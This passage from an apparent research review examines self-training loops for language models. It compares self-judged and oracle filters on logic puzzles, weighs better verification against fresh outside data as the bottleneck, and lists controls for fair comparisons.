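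$$\frac{q}{2}\,\big\{J_{\text{mix}}(h')-J_{\text{mix}}(h)\big\}$$

Suppose that 30% of pairs contain exactly one adequate answer, and a new selector finds it 80% of the time instead of 60%. The gain is 0.15 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 6 points. If only 10% of pairs were mixed, the same selector would add 2 points, and if none were, it would add nothing. The source determines how much a better filter helps, because the formula multiplies the two. Xu and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed, so the formula covers the choice between finished answers, but a training loop depends on the same choice.

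Some changes improve both the source and the filter. When Strozzi showed the solver five input-output pairs instead of two, the selection loss fell from 14.5 points to 3.0 and the coverage loss from 54.0 to 47.5. The extra pairs gave the solver more information about the task and the interpreter more to check.

### Changing the filter in a training loop

These splits describe how well a filter chooses at one moment. To measure how much a filter contributes to training, researchers have to replace it and keep everything else the same. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using knights-and-knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, if A says B is a knave, and B says both are knights, then A must be a knight and B a knave.

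In their self-judged loop, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. The loop accepts a solution if a set share of the judgements, usually 60%, are favourable, rejects it if the same share are unfavourable, and otherwise discards it. Training then raises the probability of accepted solutions relative to rejected ones for the same puzzle, a method called direct preference optimisation. In the comparison loop, an oracle (a program that has the true answers) replaces the judge. Accuracy on new puzzles with two to eight people was as follows:

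| Training puzzles | Self-judged | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 2–5 people, mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The self-judged figure for the mixed puzzles uses a threshold of 80%, which worked best there; a threshold of 60% gave only 36.9%. With the best threshold for each set of puzzles, the self-judge achieved about three-fifths of the oracle's improvement. With Qwen2.5-7B, the self-judge gained only 2 points, compared with the oracle's 13. Qi and colleagues also varied the number of solutions and judgements for the Gemma model. The best balance they report reached 41.7% in one round, so more computation did not make up for the missing answers.

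They identify the judge's recall, another name for its true-positive rate, as an important bottleneck. A judge that rejects sound solutions leaves the loop with few good examples to prefer. They tested the judges on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions:

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 52% | 42% | 0.10 |
| 4 billion, after one round | 62% | 18% | 0.44 |
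| 1 billion, untrained | 32% | 30% | 0.02 |
| 1 billion, after one round | 36% | 22% | 0.14 |

The two untrained judges had similar overall accuracy, but the larger one had better recall and gained far more from self-judged training (9.7 points versus 0.6). This is weak evidence that recall in particular explains the difference. With 50 solutions in each group, every initial percentage has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The larger judge also had a higher J, and after one round it improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions.

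The smaller model was also a much weaker solver. Before training, it solved 7.8% of the test puzzles, compared with 7.1% for random guessing. Using an oracle as the judge still raised this to 12.5%, so the model's attempts contained something useful that it failed to identify when it judged them itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the judge was too weak, but not that low recall was the reason.

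Self-judged training left coverage almost unchanged. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts, stayed near 78%. If we treat the single attempt as the chosen answer, the share of puzzles the model could solve but chose a wrong answer for fell from 47.0% to 34.7%, and the share it never solved went from 22.0% to 21.2%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly favours solutions the model could already reach. But a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, and one with eight people has only 256. Random guessing would solve about 60% of the test puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, so the steady 78% is weak evidence of reasoning ability.

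In one case, the self-judged loop came close to the oracle loop. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model revised its solutions after written criticism from its own judge, and training on the revisions raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for the oracle loop. However, the oracle only labelled first attempts, whereas revision also gave the self-judged loop better candidates. The better source may have compensated for the worse filter, and running the oracle on revised solutions would show by how much.

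### Changing the source

Qi and colleagues' results also show what different puzzles are worth. After a self-judged round on puzzles with two or three people, the 4-billion-parameter model had a second round that varied in both its puzzles and its filter:

| Puzzles in the second round | Self-judged | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones, with 2–3 people | 43.3% | 53.2% |
| Harder ones, with 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

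Replacing the judge with the oracle added 8.5 to 9.9 points. Replacing the easy puzzles with harder ones added at most 1.5, which is less than the typical spread between repeated tests, so the harder puzzles may have made no difference. This result strongly favours the filter as the limit, but it tests the source only weakly, because the harder puzzles follow the same rules as the easy ones and need the same kind of reasoning.

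A second experiment keeps the verifier the same and changes which questions it answers. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, the learners are small program searches rather than language models. The researchers built 11,250 rules that each produce a sequence of zeros and ones, and picked 48 as hidden targets. Each loop started with the first eight symbols of a sequence, added one more in each of 14 cycles, and then had to predict another 64.

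| Where each added symbol comes from | Symbols predicted correctly | Rules identified | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own current best rule | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| The true sequence, where the likeliest rules disagree most | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

(A rule that a loop never identified counts as 15 cycles.)

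The closed loop did little better than a coin toss throughout. Like the other loops, it was consistent with every symbol it had accepted, so internal consistency could not distinguish the loops that were learning from those that were not.

The two open loops received the same number of true symbols from the same verifier. The loop that chose its positions well identified six more rules and took 30% less time on average to identify a rule. The reason is the same as in the number game, where checking 8 settles the rule but checking 12 doesn't help. With more cycles, the loop that chose positions at random would probably have caught up, so the choice of positions mainly affected speed. Speed can still decide the outcome when each answer requires an expensive experiment.

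The gain from the closed loop to random questions was much larger, at 45 points. It is hard to attribute to either the filter or the source, because this verifier returns the true symbol instead of judging a proposed one. It therefore filters out wrong rules and is also the loop's only source of new facts. The oracle for the logic puzzles has a similar double role. It filters better than the self-judge because it holds answers that the model lacks.

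Fewer experiments with language models change only the source. The closest is SPICE's ablation, in which self-play scored 3.2 points higher with documents than without them.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

To credit a difference to one part of a loop, researchers have to keep the others the same:

- The base model should be the same. Qi and colleagues' self-judged Qwen model scored 51.5% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 32.8% for a model from Absolute Zero. But their loop started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 49.7%, and Absolute Zero started from a model without that tuning. The self-judged loop itself contributed only 1.8 points. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not controlled.
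- The problems should be the same, along with any documents, hints or worked examples that accompany them.
- The outside labels should be equal in number, including those used to choose settings. One self-judged round improved the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 3.6 points when the judge's threshold was 60%, and by nothing when it was 80%. Anyone who picked the threshold by looking at test scores would be letting the test answers into the loop.
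- The number of samples per problem should be the same, since it changes the coverage loss.
- The training computation should include the filter's share. For each logic puzzle, the self-judged loop produced eight solutions and 128 judgements, while the oracle loop produced only the eight solutions. With the same computation, the oracle loop could have sampled many more solutions, so equal sampling probably understated its advantage.
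- The final test should use unseen problems, the same number of attempts, and a scoring method independent of the loop's own filter.

A comparison of an oracle with a self-judge cannot give both loops the same labels, because the labels are what the oracle adds. Researchers can instead report how many labels the oracle used and add a third loop that uses the same labels differently, for instance as ordinary training examples. That would show whether the labels help more in the filter or in the training data.

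### More outside data for one loop

Suppose a developer tests a new judge. The loop with the old judge trains on 1,000 problems and scores 60%. The loop with the new judge trains on the same problems plus a collection of documents, and scores 68%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the 8-point gain came from the judge, because the training data changed too. If the old judge would have reached 67% with the documents, they account for 7 of the 8 points and the new judge adds only 1.

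A milder version of this affects the headline result of the puzzle study. Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of about 8–13% between self-judged and oracle training. The upper figure comes from comparing 40.7% after one self-judged round with 53.3% after two stages of training that ended with the oracle, so the oracle's side had an extra stage and extra puzzles. When both sides had the same two stages, the gap was 8.5 points. When both had one round on the same puzzles, it was 5.9 points, so more than half of the 12.6-point difference comes from the extra stage.

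Outside data can also raise a score without a change to the filter. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, answers from DeepSeek-V3 did this for a Llama model.

### Why one round is not enough

The self-judged puzzle loop's accuracy rose 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Each gain was about 30% of the one before. If that pattern continued, accuracy would level off at about 44.4%, barely above the 44.1% it reached after the third round.

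Nobody could have predicted this from the first round. Suppose two loops each gain 10 points in that round. If each later gain in the first loop is 30% of the one before, its total gain approaches 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points. If each later gain in the second loop is 80% of the one before, its total approaches 50. Both loops have gained the same amount after one round, so a developer needs to run at least a second round to see any difference.

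Later rounds can reverse an early result. R-Zero's gains turned into losses, and Xinyu Zhang's step checks did worse than the answer check at first but better by the end. Small early differences can also come from chance, so a useful comparison repeats the whole training run with different random seeds. In Strozzi's first run, gains on hard problems seemed to grow from one round to the next, but in the average over four runs they shrank.

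### The case for each side

People who regard verification as the bottleneck can argue that, without a good filter, extra material only adds mistakes to the training data. A developer can always draw more candidates. In the eigenvalue task, this raised the share of matrices with a correct answer from 20% to 60%, but the model's own choices did not improve. For the logic puzzles, a better filter added about ten points in the second round, while new puzzles added almost nothing. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model got worse at programming after training on its own unfiltered answers and better after training on the answers it had verified. Tayal and colleagues call filter quality a critical bottleneck, particularly because a model that judges its own work can amplify its biases.

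The case for fresh signal is that a filter can only choose from what it receives. Strozzi's critic came within 1.5 points of perfect selection, yet more than half of the problems still had no correct candidate. Similarly, *Self-Verified Distillation* found that stricter filtering helped only if the model wrote enough answers for some to survive on most problems. The largest gains from better filters also came from filters with outside information. The oracle had the true answers, the critic learned from hidden pairs, and the verifier for the binary sequences read the true symbols. More self-judgement did not have the same effect. Someone who holds this view can therefore count every result in favour of better filters as evidence for fresh signal.

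This objection is right about where the information came from, but the filter still matters. In the puzzle loop, the useful outside information was the answers, and harder puzzles did not replace them. A developer with a limited budget still has to decide whether to spend it on checking answers or on new material, and the split between selection loss and coverage loss gives a reasonable first guess. If selection loss is large at the number of samples the loop will use, a better check can recover more. If coverage loss is large, the loop more urgently needs new problems, a teacher, documents or a way to explore.

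The likely limit therefore differs between kinds of loop:

| Loop | What enters from outside | What filters | Likely limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checked | Problems and reference answers | Comparison with the stored answer | Source: problems the model never solves | Good: STaR stalled on such problems, and several trained models solved fewer problems than their base models given many attempts |
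| Self-judged | Problems | The model's own verdicts | Filter: errors the model cannot recognise | Good for logic puzzles: usually well below an oracle, with one near match |
| Majority-vote | Problems | The most common answer | Filter: shared errors, then agreement without solving | Good for one Qwen model: votes from the untrained model prevented the collapse |
| Self-written problems | The rules of a code interpreter, or nothing | The interpreter, or a vote | Filter if votes supply the labels; variety of problems if code does | Moderate: R-Zero's labels became less accurate, but this only partly explains its decline |
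| Document-based | Documents | Answers taken from a hidden passage | Source: relevant documents, and whether training absorbs their facts | Moderate: SPICE's ablation, which cannot separate new facts from better practice |
| Formally checked | Axioms, formal statements and human proofs | A proof checker | Source: finding proofs and stating useful problems | Moderate: AlphaProof did worst where its translations were poorest, but the subject may also be harder |
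| Experimental | Measurements | A rule applied to the measured result | Source: the number, cost and noise of experiments | Limited: SATLUTION and AlphaEvolve used fast automatic tests, so the case for slow experiments rests mainly on arithmetic |
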